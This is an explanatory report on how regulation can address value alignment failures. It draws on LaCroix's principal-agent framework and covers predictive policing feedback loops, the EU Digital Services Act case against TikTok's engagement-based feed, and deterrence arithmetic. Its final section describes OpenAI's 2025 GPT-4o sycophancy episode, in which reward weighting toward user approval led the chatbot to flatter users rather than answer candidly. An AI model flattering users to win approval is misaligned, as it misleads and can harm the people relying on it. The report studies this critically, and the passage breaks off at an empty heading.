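# Regulation as a remedy for value alignment failures in deployed AI systems

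## Value alignment failures and what regulation can act on

Value alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people want from them. A value alignment failure occurs when a system in use pursues something other than what the people it serves or affects want or are owed. Even a system that does exactly what its builders specified can serve the wrong goal, or serve one party at another's expense. Engineers try to prevent such failures by changing how they build and train systems. Legislatures, regulators and courts can respond with bans, reporting duties, fines and damages. Whether these remedies work depends a good deal on what caused the failure.

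Predictive policing is an example that involves no advanced technology. Police departments use software to forecast where crime is likely and send patrols there. The purpose, charitably described, is to reduce crime by putting officers where they do the most good. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from records of past arrests. Those records are a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime. Police made more arrests where they had patrolled heavily. The software treats those arrests as a sign of risk, so departments send more patrols to the same places.

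A hypothetical example shows how the loop works. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons 60 of a city's 100 patrols go to the first and 40 to the second. If every patrol makes the same number of arrests, 60 per cent of arrests will be in the first district. Software that divides patrols in proportion to arrests will send 60 to the first district again next year, and nobody will be able to tell from the arrest data that crime is equal in the two districts. Software that sends extra patrols to whichever district has more arrests will widen the gap every year, even if nobody intends it to.

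### Three places where a system can go wrong

LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, explains such cases with the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal hands a task to an agent, as a client does with a lawyer or shareholders do with a manager, and the agent may then act against the principal's interests. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent. On his "structural definition", a value alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and at least one of two conditions holds: the system's objective function (the mathematical statement of what it optimises) differs from the person's true objective, or there is an information gap between the person and the system.

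The analogy with the principal-agent problem in economics is inexact. Between two people, differing interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. With full information, the principal could write a contract that brings even a selfish agent into line, and without it, even a well-meaning agent can go astray. An AI system has no interests of its own, only the objective that people gave it. Nobody can write down a complete objective for a complicated task, just as nobody can write a complete contract for one, so a badly specified objective is enough by itself to cause a failure.

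LaCroix derives three axes of misalignment from this. The objectives axis concerns the gap between a proxy and the actual goal, as when arrests are used as a proxy for crime. The principals axis concerns whose goals count. A police department may be satisfied with more arrests per patrol, while residents of a heavily patrolled street want both safety and an end to police searches of their children.

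The information axis concerns what people can see and check. A buyer may not know what a system can do before using it, which economists call adverse selection. An operator may be unable to observe how the system reaches its outputs (moral hazard), and an outsider such as a court may be unable to confirm that an output meets the intended goal (non-verifiability). A police chief looking at a map of "high-risk" streets faces some version of these problems, because the chief can't tell from the map whether burglaries or last year's patrols made a street dark red.

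Fixing one axis does not fix the others and can make them worse. A more faithful objective may need more data and a more complicated model, which fewer people can inspect. Involving more groups in the decision makes the objective harder to state. For the same reason, a system can match one party's goals closely and another's badly, so LaCroix thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. He expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had a narrow target that its developers could state formally and few parties with competing demands. He offers his account as a structural claim, not a theorem, and a single easy case is weak support for it, but it fits the cases where problems have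 occurred.

LaCroix also divides the people around a system into two groups. "Shareholders" are those who build, deploy, profit from, regulate or use the system, and "stakeholders" are those it affects, directly or indirectly. The groups often overlap, and he expects the most consequential failures to occur where they do not. In predictive policing, for example, the vendor and the police department choose the data and see the results, while residents can do neither.

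LaCroix counts both groups as principals, which creates a problem for his definition. *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026), a review of the book in which LaCroix developed the same framework, gives the example of a child who never used the technology but was killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but it is strange to call it a delegation problem when part of the injustice is that nobody delegated anything on her behalf. Nyrup also doubts how closely the information axis resembles its economic model, because a human agent usually knows more about his own conduct than the principal does, while an AI system may have no access to facts about its own behaviour. Nyrup suggests keeping the name "value alignment" for the objectives axis and treating the rest as a wider family of delegation problems.

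The first objection seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish principals from stakeholders. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the system acts, such as its developer, operator or user. A stakeholder is anyone the system affects. Calling the resident who never chose the software a stakeholder doesn't imply that she gave it a task. The proposal about naming is less attractive for anyone interested in law. If "value alignment" meant only the objectives axis, a system that faithfully pursued its operator's goal while harming everyone else would count as aligned, and those are the cases in which outsiders have most reason to want regulation. Nyrup concedes that the point may be a quibble about terms.

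### Why some failures call for governance

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) sorts alignment failures by whose goals the system fails to serve. Direct alignment means that a system serves its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others, while social alignment means that it serves society's goals, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

Korinek and Balwit give two examples. Ted builds software to screen résumés and removes race from the training data because he wants it free of racial bias. The software uses names, addresses and schools instead, and its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises the time people spend on a social network. When he learns that it increases political polarisation, he leaves it unchanged. This is a failure of social alignment.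 If Mark is instead dismayed by the polarisation, it becomes a failure of direct alignment, even though the software and the harm are the same.

Mark's attitude matters for the choice of remedy. A dismayed Mark is able and willing to repair his model and lacks only a method, whereas an indifferent Mark might not use even the best method. Korinek and Balwit argue that a system's operator has its own reasons to solve direct alignment but may treat social alignment as an afterthought. The harms fall on others as externalities, which are effects that people did not agree to and are not compensated for. Informal pressure from employees or customers helps somewhat, but it works better on individuals than on corporations. Korinek and Balwit therefore see a need for governance, by which they mean rules and institutions that make operators take these harms into account.

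For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment requires a balance of benefits and external costs that society would choose, not the removal of every external cost. A system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having. But society often has not chosen a balance. Majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule short of dictatorship avoids such problems in general. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, a ranking that covers only the choices on which people broadly agree. Nearly everyone ranks saving lives above not saving them, for example, but fewer would agree on how many extra patrols a given fall in burglary is worth.

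### Technical, participatory and legal remedies

A technical remedy changes the system itself, through its data, its objective, its training or the checks that engineers run on it. The best-known method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company starts with a language model trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict how highly people would rate any given answer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on that prediction. The method turns a goal that nobody can write down, such as being helpful, into something a computer can optimise. But the predicted rating is again a proxy, and the company decides who rates the answers and under what instructions. LaCroix adds that the method as usually practised aims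 at average preferences and so obscures real differences between groups. He also doubts that engineers can measure how far a system falls short on a complicated social goal, because a reliable measure would need a formal statement of the true goal, and anyone who had one would already have used it as the objective.

A participatory remedy lets affected people help decide what a system should do. Residents of a patrolled district might have a say in whether arrests for minor offences should enter the data, or whether the department should use the software at all. Researchers have also built participation into the systems themselves. One technique, jury learning, models the judgements of different evaluators separately instead of averaging them, and a program called the Habermas Machine tries to approximate democratic deliberation among people who disagree. Some philosophers argue that a fair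 process for choosing values can substitute for agreement on the values themselves. LaCroix objects that people can agree on a procedure and still end up with a poor proxy inside a model that nobody can inspect, and that those with more expertise or power will tend to steer the procedure. An operator can also consult people and then ignore them unless something requires it to take their views into account.

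Legal remedies impose state-enforced duties on the people who build or run a system, or give state-enforced rights to those it harms. Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through bans, minimum standards, licences, or a duty to assess a system's likely impact, as builders of motorways and airports do for their projects. Ex post regulation applies afterwards, through liability to the injured or penalties to the state. A tax on a harmful activity differs from these measures because it makes the activity more expensive but lets the operator decide how much of it to carry on. Unlike the other remedies, law can bind an operator that does not want to change. Korinek and Balwit also see an advantage in setting norms for AI systems directly, as well as for the companies behind them. For example, a lending algorithm is easier to test for bias than the case-by-case decisions of loan officers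 were.

LaCroix matches institutions to his axes, and legal instruments can be matched to them in much the same way. On the objectives axis, prohibitions, mandatory standards and liability limit what a system may optimise and make some proxies expensive to use. A city could forbid its police to train software on arrests for minor offences. On the information axis, the law can create duties to inform, such as transparency requirements, audits and incident reports. These change who knows about the objective but not the objective itself. On the principals axis, the law can govern whose interests count, for example through anti-discrimination rules, rights to contest a decision, or a requirement to consult residents before a purchase. Full compliance with a law aimed at the wrong axis can change little. If the police department already knows that its data reflect past patrols and does not mind,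 a duty to publish the data will not change where it patrols.

### When a sanction changes a design

Suppose now that the operator is a company, that its design is profitable, and that the design harms others. A simple condition from the economics of law enforcement describes when the threat of a sanction will make the company change course. Let *G* be the gain from keeping the harmful design instead of the next best lawful one, *p* the probability that the company will actually have to pay a sanction, and *S* the size of that sanction. A company that cares only about expected profit changes the design when

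*p* × *S* > *G*.

A company cannot pay more than it has. If its assets are *A*, the most that any court or regulator can collect is the smaller of *S* and *A*, and the condition becomes

*p* × min(*S*, *A*) > *G*.

The figures below are invented. In every row the harmful design brings in an extra $40 million.

| Case (invented figures) | Probability of sanction | Sanction in the statute | Company's assets | Expected sanction | Result |
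|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 20% | $150m | $10bn | $30m | Keeps the design |
| Same company, larger fine | 20% | $250m | $10bn | $50m | Changes it |
| Same company, better enforcement | 30% | $150m | $10bn | $45m | Changes it |
| Small company, larger fine | 20% | $250m | $120m | $24m | Keeps the design |

In the last row, raising the fine to a billion dollars would not deter the company, because it has only $120 million to lose. Only a higher probability of being fined would help, and it would have to exceed one in three (40 divided by 120). If the gain were larger than the company's assets, no fine at any probability would be enough. An ex ante rule can avoid this problem, because a regulator that withholds permission prevents the gain whatever the company's assets, though somebody still has to catch companies that release a product without permission.

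The condition describes when a company will change its design, not whether it should. Suppose the design in the example causes $60 million of harm to others. For the company to bear that cost in full, the expected sanction must equal the harm, so the sanction itself must be $60 million divided by the 0.2 probability that it is imposed, or $300 million. A company facing that sanction keeps its design only when its gain exceeds the harm, which is the balance that Korinek and Balwit ask for. Damages that only repay a victim's loss are too low to achieve this whenever some offenders escape.

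The model omits reputation, legal costs and court orders, which companies also care about, and personal liability, which executives may fear more than a fine on their employer. It also assumes that operators know what their systems do. Ted did not know, and a fine could only have given him a reason to look. The model is also of little use for understanding a police department, which earns no profit from its software and pays its fines with public money.

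The probability of punishment, *p*, is the easiest quantity in the condition to overlook, because a legislature can quickly enact a large fine without providing the inspectors to enforce it. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, with penalties that can reach thousands of dollars a day. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost 55 per cent of trials in one sample were in violation and that officials had avoided punishing anyone. Because *p* was close to zero, the size of the daily penalty hardly mattered.

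### How a rule can miss

Guha and his co-authors, lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, use the example to argue more broadly that rules for AI can go wrong much as AI systems do. They call this the "regulatory alignment problem", which has two parts.

Regulatory mismatch means that a rule does not reduce the harm it was meant to reduce. For example, a tax on computing for AI is a poor way to reduce carbon emissions, because other computing and other industries emit carbon too, and a general carbon tax would cover them all. Technical details can also cause mismatch. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding statistical noise to data, and engineers choose the settings that determine how much. A law that required differential privacy without specifying those settings would allow a company to comply while protecting almost nobody.

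A value conflict arises when a rule reduces one harm but undermines another social value or regulatory goal. For example, an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but privacy law requires public bodies to collect as little of this data as possible. Guha and colleagues report that when a presidential order required US federal agencies to assess their programmes for disparities, 21 of 25 named data problems as an obstacle. Anyone checking predictive policing for its effects on minorities would face the same conflict. Better drafting can fix a mismatch, but resolving a value conflict requires someone to decide which value gives way. Guha and colleagues warn legislators against handing that decision to private bodies by treating the application of words like "fairness" as a neutral technical exercise.

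They apply both ideas to the four instruments that American legislators propose most often. Their distinctions are approximate, since real laws mix the types.

| Instrument | What it requires | Applies before release? | Government review? | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling the public about a system | No | No | Readers may be unable to check or use the information |
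| Registration | Telling the government about a system | Yes | Limited | The criteria for registering may not track risk |
| Licensing | Meeting set criteria before building or releasing a system | Yes | Yes | Agreed standards are lacking, and large companies bear the cost more easily |
| Auditing | Having an auditor verify that a system complies | No | Yes | Independent auditors are hard to secure, and audits are expensive |

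Disclosure rules leave the work of providing information to companies. Guha and colleagues find from research on other industries that disclosure helps when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Fuel-economy figures help someone choosing between two similar cars, but a resident of an over-patrolled street cannot choose another police force, even after reading every document about the software. Governments can also struggle to disclose their own systems. A 2020 order required federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, but at best half of those with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system. Disclosure can also backfire. In several experiments, advisers who had declared a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and their clients found it harder to refuse.

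Registration depends on a threshold, and any threshold is an imperfect proxy. If the law uses a model's size to stand for its danger, better methods will soon give models below the threshold the same abilities as those above it. Companies will also design around the threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just below the limit. Registration has the more modest benefit of giving each system a fixed identity, so that officials who receive several complaints can tell whether they concern the same product.

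Licensing gives a regulator the most control, because it can refuse a license. It also requires the most from the regulator, which must define what counts as safe enough for a technology whose uses vary enormously. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Guha's group, estimated that the necessary agency and standards would take months, if not years, to set up, and warned that the burden could push out smaller companies and useful safety research. Auditing requires a suitable auditor. No American agency was well placed or funded to do the job when the group wrote, and outside auditors have to be independent of the companies whose systems they examine.

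Much of their evidence comes from analogies with securities, food labels and drug trials, and they set politics aside, so their conclusions about AI rules are predictions more than findings. They do not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Stanford HAI favours adverse event reports, like those that drug companies file when a medicine harms a patient, and third-party audits under government oversight. Both supply information that only the companies now hold, without requiring a large increase in government staff. In terms of the deterrence condition, they make harm more likely to be found, and a small company with little to lose has more reason to fear detection than a larger fine.

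## Recommender feeds: TikTok under the EU Digital Services Act

TikTok's "For You" feed is an endless stream of short videos. A recommender system, software that ranks items by a user's predicted reaction, picks each video based on what the user watched and liked before. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X also use recommender systems. Longer viewing brings in more advertising revenue, so the companies have good reason to favour whatever holds attention, whether or not people are later glad they watched it.

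The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024, and in November 2026 it accused the company of breaking EU law through the way it ranks videos. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The case concerns what a system in daily use optimises, whereas most rules for AI deal with what companies must disclose or check.

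### How a feed is ranked

For each video it might show next, the system estimates how likely the user is to react in certain ways, such as watching to the end, pressing "like" or sharing. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten such reactions, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a December 2021 press report that TikTok's ranking drew on similar estimates, namely a user's expected viewing time and the chances of a like or a comment.

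In the simplest version, the company gives each reaction a weight, multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(watch to end) + *w*₂ × P(like) + *w*₃ × P(share)

The feed shows the video with the highest score next. In the invented example below, a like has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 2.

| Video | Chance of watching to end | Chance of liking | Chance of sharing | Score with a watching weight of 1 | Score with a watching weight of 0.5 |
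|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting clip | 80% | 5% | 2% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Cooking lesson | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.55 |

When watching has a weight of 1, the dieting clip ranks first. Halving that weight puts the cooking lesson first, although the videos, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a weight of 0.7.

The company could also reverse the order by counting a reaction that it had ignored. Suppose the user has a 10 per cent chance of pressing "not interested" on the dieting clip and a 1 per cent chance of pressing it on the cooking lesson. If that reaction has a weight of −2, the dieting clip scores 0.69 and the cooking lesson 0.78, even with the full weight on watching. People at the company choose these weights, and a regulator could require different ones without understanding much about how the model makes its predictions.

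The predictions change as the user reacts. Suppose she watches and likes several dieting clips, and her predicted chance of liking the next one rises from 5 to 35 per cent. The dieting clip now scores higher with a watching weight of 0.5, by 0.79 to 0.55, and even with a weight of zero, by 0.39 to 0.30. Predictive policing has a similar feedback loop.

### Whether people want what they watch

Ranking by engagement rests on the assumption that people want more of whatever they react to. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm had selected for each participant and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported which emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and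 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets typically varied). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. But earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so an engineer who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users liked the algorithm better.

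Milli and colleagues also assembled a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more opinions that the user already held. A later study of young adults' news feeds, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), gives less reason to worry about this, because feeds that participants arranged themselves exposed them to opposing views at a similar level. These feeds also resembled the engagement-maximising order less than a random shuffle did.

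It is harder to show that ranking draws people towards material they would not otherwise have found. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had long suspected YouTube of leading viewers step by step to political extremism. Milli and colleagues made their own comparison with followed accounts to try to separate what users had chosen from what the algorithm added.

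Other researchers have tested the effects of changing the ranking. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another did this and also moved down insults and outrage, and a third inserted news from credible outlets.

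Across all five, hostility between supporters of opposing parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. As part of that drop, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes in use are small, which suggests that a company could rank differently without losing much of its audience. But participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and the experiment found no effect on well-being.

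None of these experiments involved TikTok, and they mostly concern politics rather than teenagers' mental health. They are decent evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people say they want, but much weaker evidence that another ranking would make anyone healthier, which matters because the Commission's case depends on harm to health.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, which has about 170 million.

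Article 34 of the Act requires very large online platforms such as TikTok to assess every year the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the platform's recommender system contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires the platform to mitigate them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changes to the algorithm. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, must check its compliance at least once a year.

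TikTok must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling its users. Only 0.2 per cent of users choose it, according to an EU official cited in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság (*Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok*, 2026). Most users may prefer a personalised feed, or they may not know about the alternative. Either way, almost all of them still use the default feed.

Article 28 separately requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), the guidelines call for platforms to turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default and not to expose them to endless scrolling. They are more concrete than the Act's general language about risk.

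To enforce the Act against the largest platforms, the Commission opens proceedings and collects documents, then sends the company preliminary findings, which are accusations and not a ruling. The company may inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators. It can then issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. A company can also end a case by promising changes, as TikTok did in 2025 over its public archive of advertisements, according to Reuters. The Commission is also using the Act against X over its chatbot Grok.

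### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its TikTok case on 19 February 2024. Almost two years later, on 6 February 2026, it issued preliminary findings about what it called addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It argued that constant new content puts users into an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control. It also accused TikTok of leaving out of its risk assessment some obvious signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Creatives Unite's *Europe Orders TikTok to Overhaul 'Addictive' Design in New Ruling* gives the Commission's figures: TikTok is by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, and 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. (Despite that headline, the Commission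 had made no ruling.)

TikTok already had tools for limiting use, including a default of 60 minutes a day for minors. In preliminary findings, the European Commission considered them too weak because the prompts are easy to dismiss and interrupt use only a little. It added that parental controls take time and skill that many parents lack. The Commission proposed disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

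A second set of findings, on 24 July 2026, concerned the public accounts that minors can set up. The third, on 6 November 2026, dealt with ranking directly. The Commission accused TikTok of leading users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials argued that a single video about what somebody eats in a day may do no harm, but hundreds in a row can deepen anxiety or worsen an eating disorder. They therefore wanted TikTok to change its ranking rather than remove videos.

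The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also obtained internal documents and data, and one official told reporters that they had not needed the exact algorithm. Amnesty International has reported similar results from its own research. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) writes that some accounts that began with a few sad videos were receiving videos about suicidal thoughts within an hour. TikTok disputes Amnesty's findings.

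TikTok has tried to break up these runs of videos by spacing out those on the same theme, a technique it calls dispersion. The Commission found that this does not reduce repetition enough. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission attributes the problem to the algorithm giving more weight to viewing time than to a user's express request to see less of something. In the worked example, this would be a large weight on watching and a small one on pressing "not interested".

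The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok said the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform and its commitment to safety. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok also pointed to the direct control it says users have over what they see. Neither statement addressed the Commission's most specific claim, which was about the relative weight of viewing time and explicit requests. As of 16 November, TikTok had not yet formally replied. By the start of December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision on any of the three sets of findings.

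### Who sets the objective

The Act obliges TikTok to assess and reduce risks to well-being, but it does not specify what the feed should optimise instead of engagement. TikTok first proposes an answer in its risk assessment, and the Commission can reject it. In November the Commission also named one signal that TikTok should drop and another that it should weight more heavily. In practice, the company and the regulator are negotiating the objective without users.

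One argument for leaving the law this open is that a statute naming a forbidden signal would be easy to design around and would date quickly. Another is that TikTok knows far more than any legislature about which changes would work. But Dittmer, who opposes the feed, thinks this approach puts regulators at a disadvantage, because they have to prove non-compliance without having set clear standards first. She wants binding design standards, with the burden on companies to prove that they meet them. Slaughter and May, a law firm writing about platforms' commercial interests, has asked what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign that might destroy a platform's value to creators and advertisers. Both have much the same complaint, that nobody can tell in advance what compliance requires.

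Explicit preferences seem to let each user set the objective, and they are closer than viewing time to what people say they want. But many users rarely press a button, so the system would have little data. And a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos. A feed that followed her stated preferences perfectly could still be harmful, and the Commission would need some other standard, such as health, to object to it. Engineers can build other objectives into a feed, but somebody still has to specify them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked tweets from participants' own feeds by how well they matched a specified value and showed the result beside Twitter's engagement ranking.

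The demand to drop viewing time could also be a regulatory mismatch. In the worked example, once the user had liked enough dieting clips, the feed ranked the next one first even when viewing time had a weight of zero. TikTok could also replace viewing time with other signals that track it closely, such as replays. The Commission seems aware of this, since it also asks for regular testing, but testing helps only if someone has decided what result would count as a pass.

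The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, has a related weakness. As Martin describes it, one provision would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and officials say that their TikTok investigation inspired it. If the company in the worked example gave "not interested" a weight of only −0.1, it would no longer be relying solely on engagement, but the dieting clip would still lead by 0.88 to 0.80. A rule about which signals a company uses should therefore be paired with a rule about how much they count or about the resulting feed.

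### How anyone would know that the feed had improved

TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows that the present duties produce little information about results. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok rated "online engagement risks" as a single category. It rated the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk remaining after mitigation as medium. The category covers extended use and social comparison as well as repeated exposure, so a reader cannot tell how TikTok rated rabbit holes in particular.

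The evidence for the lower rating was also irrelevant. TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules. Isola points out that one cannot tell from removals whether someone is still getting a fifth video in a row on the same theme. The report did not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measured the tools offered to users by how many people had adopted them. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, users receive successive recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive.

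A regulator could turn that into a test by setting up accounts that watch a few sad videos to the end, then recording what share of the next hundred videos have the same theme, with and without a press of "not interested". TikTok could run the comparison much more precisely on real users, and seems to have done something similar already. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, according to which the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. One member of that group was Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, after the app had shown him a run of videos about sadness and suicide. The review does not establish that the feed caused his death, but it does suggest that TikTok could estimate what its safeguards achieve. A duty to hand over the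 results of such experiments would be more useful than another rating of "medium".

A drop in repeated videos would not prove that users' health had improved. Stray and colleagues changed what people saw for six months and detected no effect on well-being, though their alternative rankings had other purposes. Repetition is still the sensible measure to start with, because a company can change it quickly and an outsider can check it, whereas proof of better health might take years. But a regulator that measured only repetition might order changes that help nobody. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is prudent but leaves companies that want to comply without an exact target.

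### Delay, fines and the American alternative

Almost 33 months passed between the opening of the case and the rabbit-hole findings. A user who was 13 when the case opened was 15 or 16 by then, and had spent that time with a feed the Commission now considers harmful. Preliminary findings do not oblige TikTok to change anything, so it can keep the design and the revenue while it prepares its defence. A final decision could lead to a court dispute, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that appeals in earlier cases had taken a year or more.

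A fine of 6 per cent of revenue could reach about $11 billion, based on a report cited by Stokel-Walker that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. But a fine deters less when the company is less likely to have to pay it, and Világgazdaság counts five EU accusations against TikTok under the bloc's online platform rules and no fines. The company also keeps earning money from the design each year it stays in place, although the Commission may consider how long a breach lasted when it sets the penalty.

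The investigation may have had some effect before any decision. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok's 2023 risk report did not mention excessive use. The 2024 report, published after the case opened, added a category for online well-being and listed the 60-minute default among its mitigation measures. The timing suggests that the case influenced at least what TikTok reported. Meta came under investigation in the same year, yet its 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram still did not treat addictive design as a separate risk.

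In the United States, people who say a platform's design harmed them have sued for damages. A plaintiff generally has to show that the design caused her own injury. The Commission needs to show only that TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, which should be easier when the harm is spread across millions of people. But a trial date can put pressure on a company well before any regulator reaches a decision. Reuters reports that TikTok settled a social media addiction lawsuit in January 2026, just before a trial against Meta and YouTube, so the jury did not rule on TikTok's design.

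A settlement can leave the ranking system unchanged. TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama, and according to Martin, EU officials said that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. The Commission is asking for a more fundamental change, but so far TikTok has paid to settle cases only in the United States.

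## Chatbots that agree too readily: lawsuits and companion chatbot laws

Like a video feed, a chatbot can fail its users by giving them what they respond to instead of what serves them. This failure usually takes the form of sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Families and state governments have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and violence. Legislatures have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing relationship with a user. The lawsuits target chatbot design more directly than most of the laws do.

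### How user approval entered the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates ChatGPT using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the chatbot behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

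Each change had looked beneficial separately. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *a* and the primary signal has the rest, then

score = (1 − *a*) × primary score + *a* × approval score

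One change to the training gives approval a weight of 0.2, and the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.66. A different change with the same effect would also look harmless if engineers tested it alone. Together, the two changes give approval a weight of 0.4, which is above the one-third weight where the order flips, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

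OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, noticed the problem by Sunday the 27th, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

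In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was a failure of direct alignment, because OpenAI had not wanted the behaviour and removed it within days without a legal order. Milder sycophancy is harder to deal with, because a company has less reason to look for it if users enjoy it and keep returning. The failure then starts to resemble that of the social network that profits from polarisation.

### What agreement does to people

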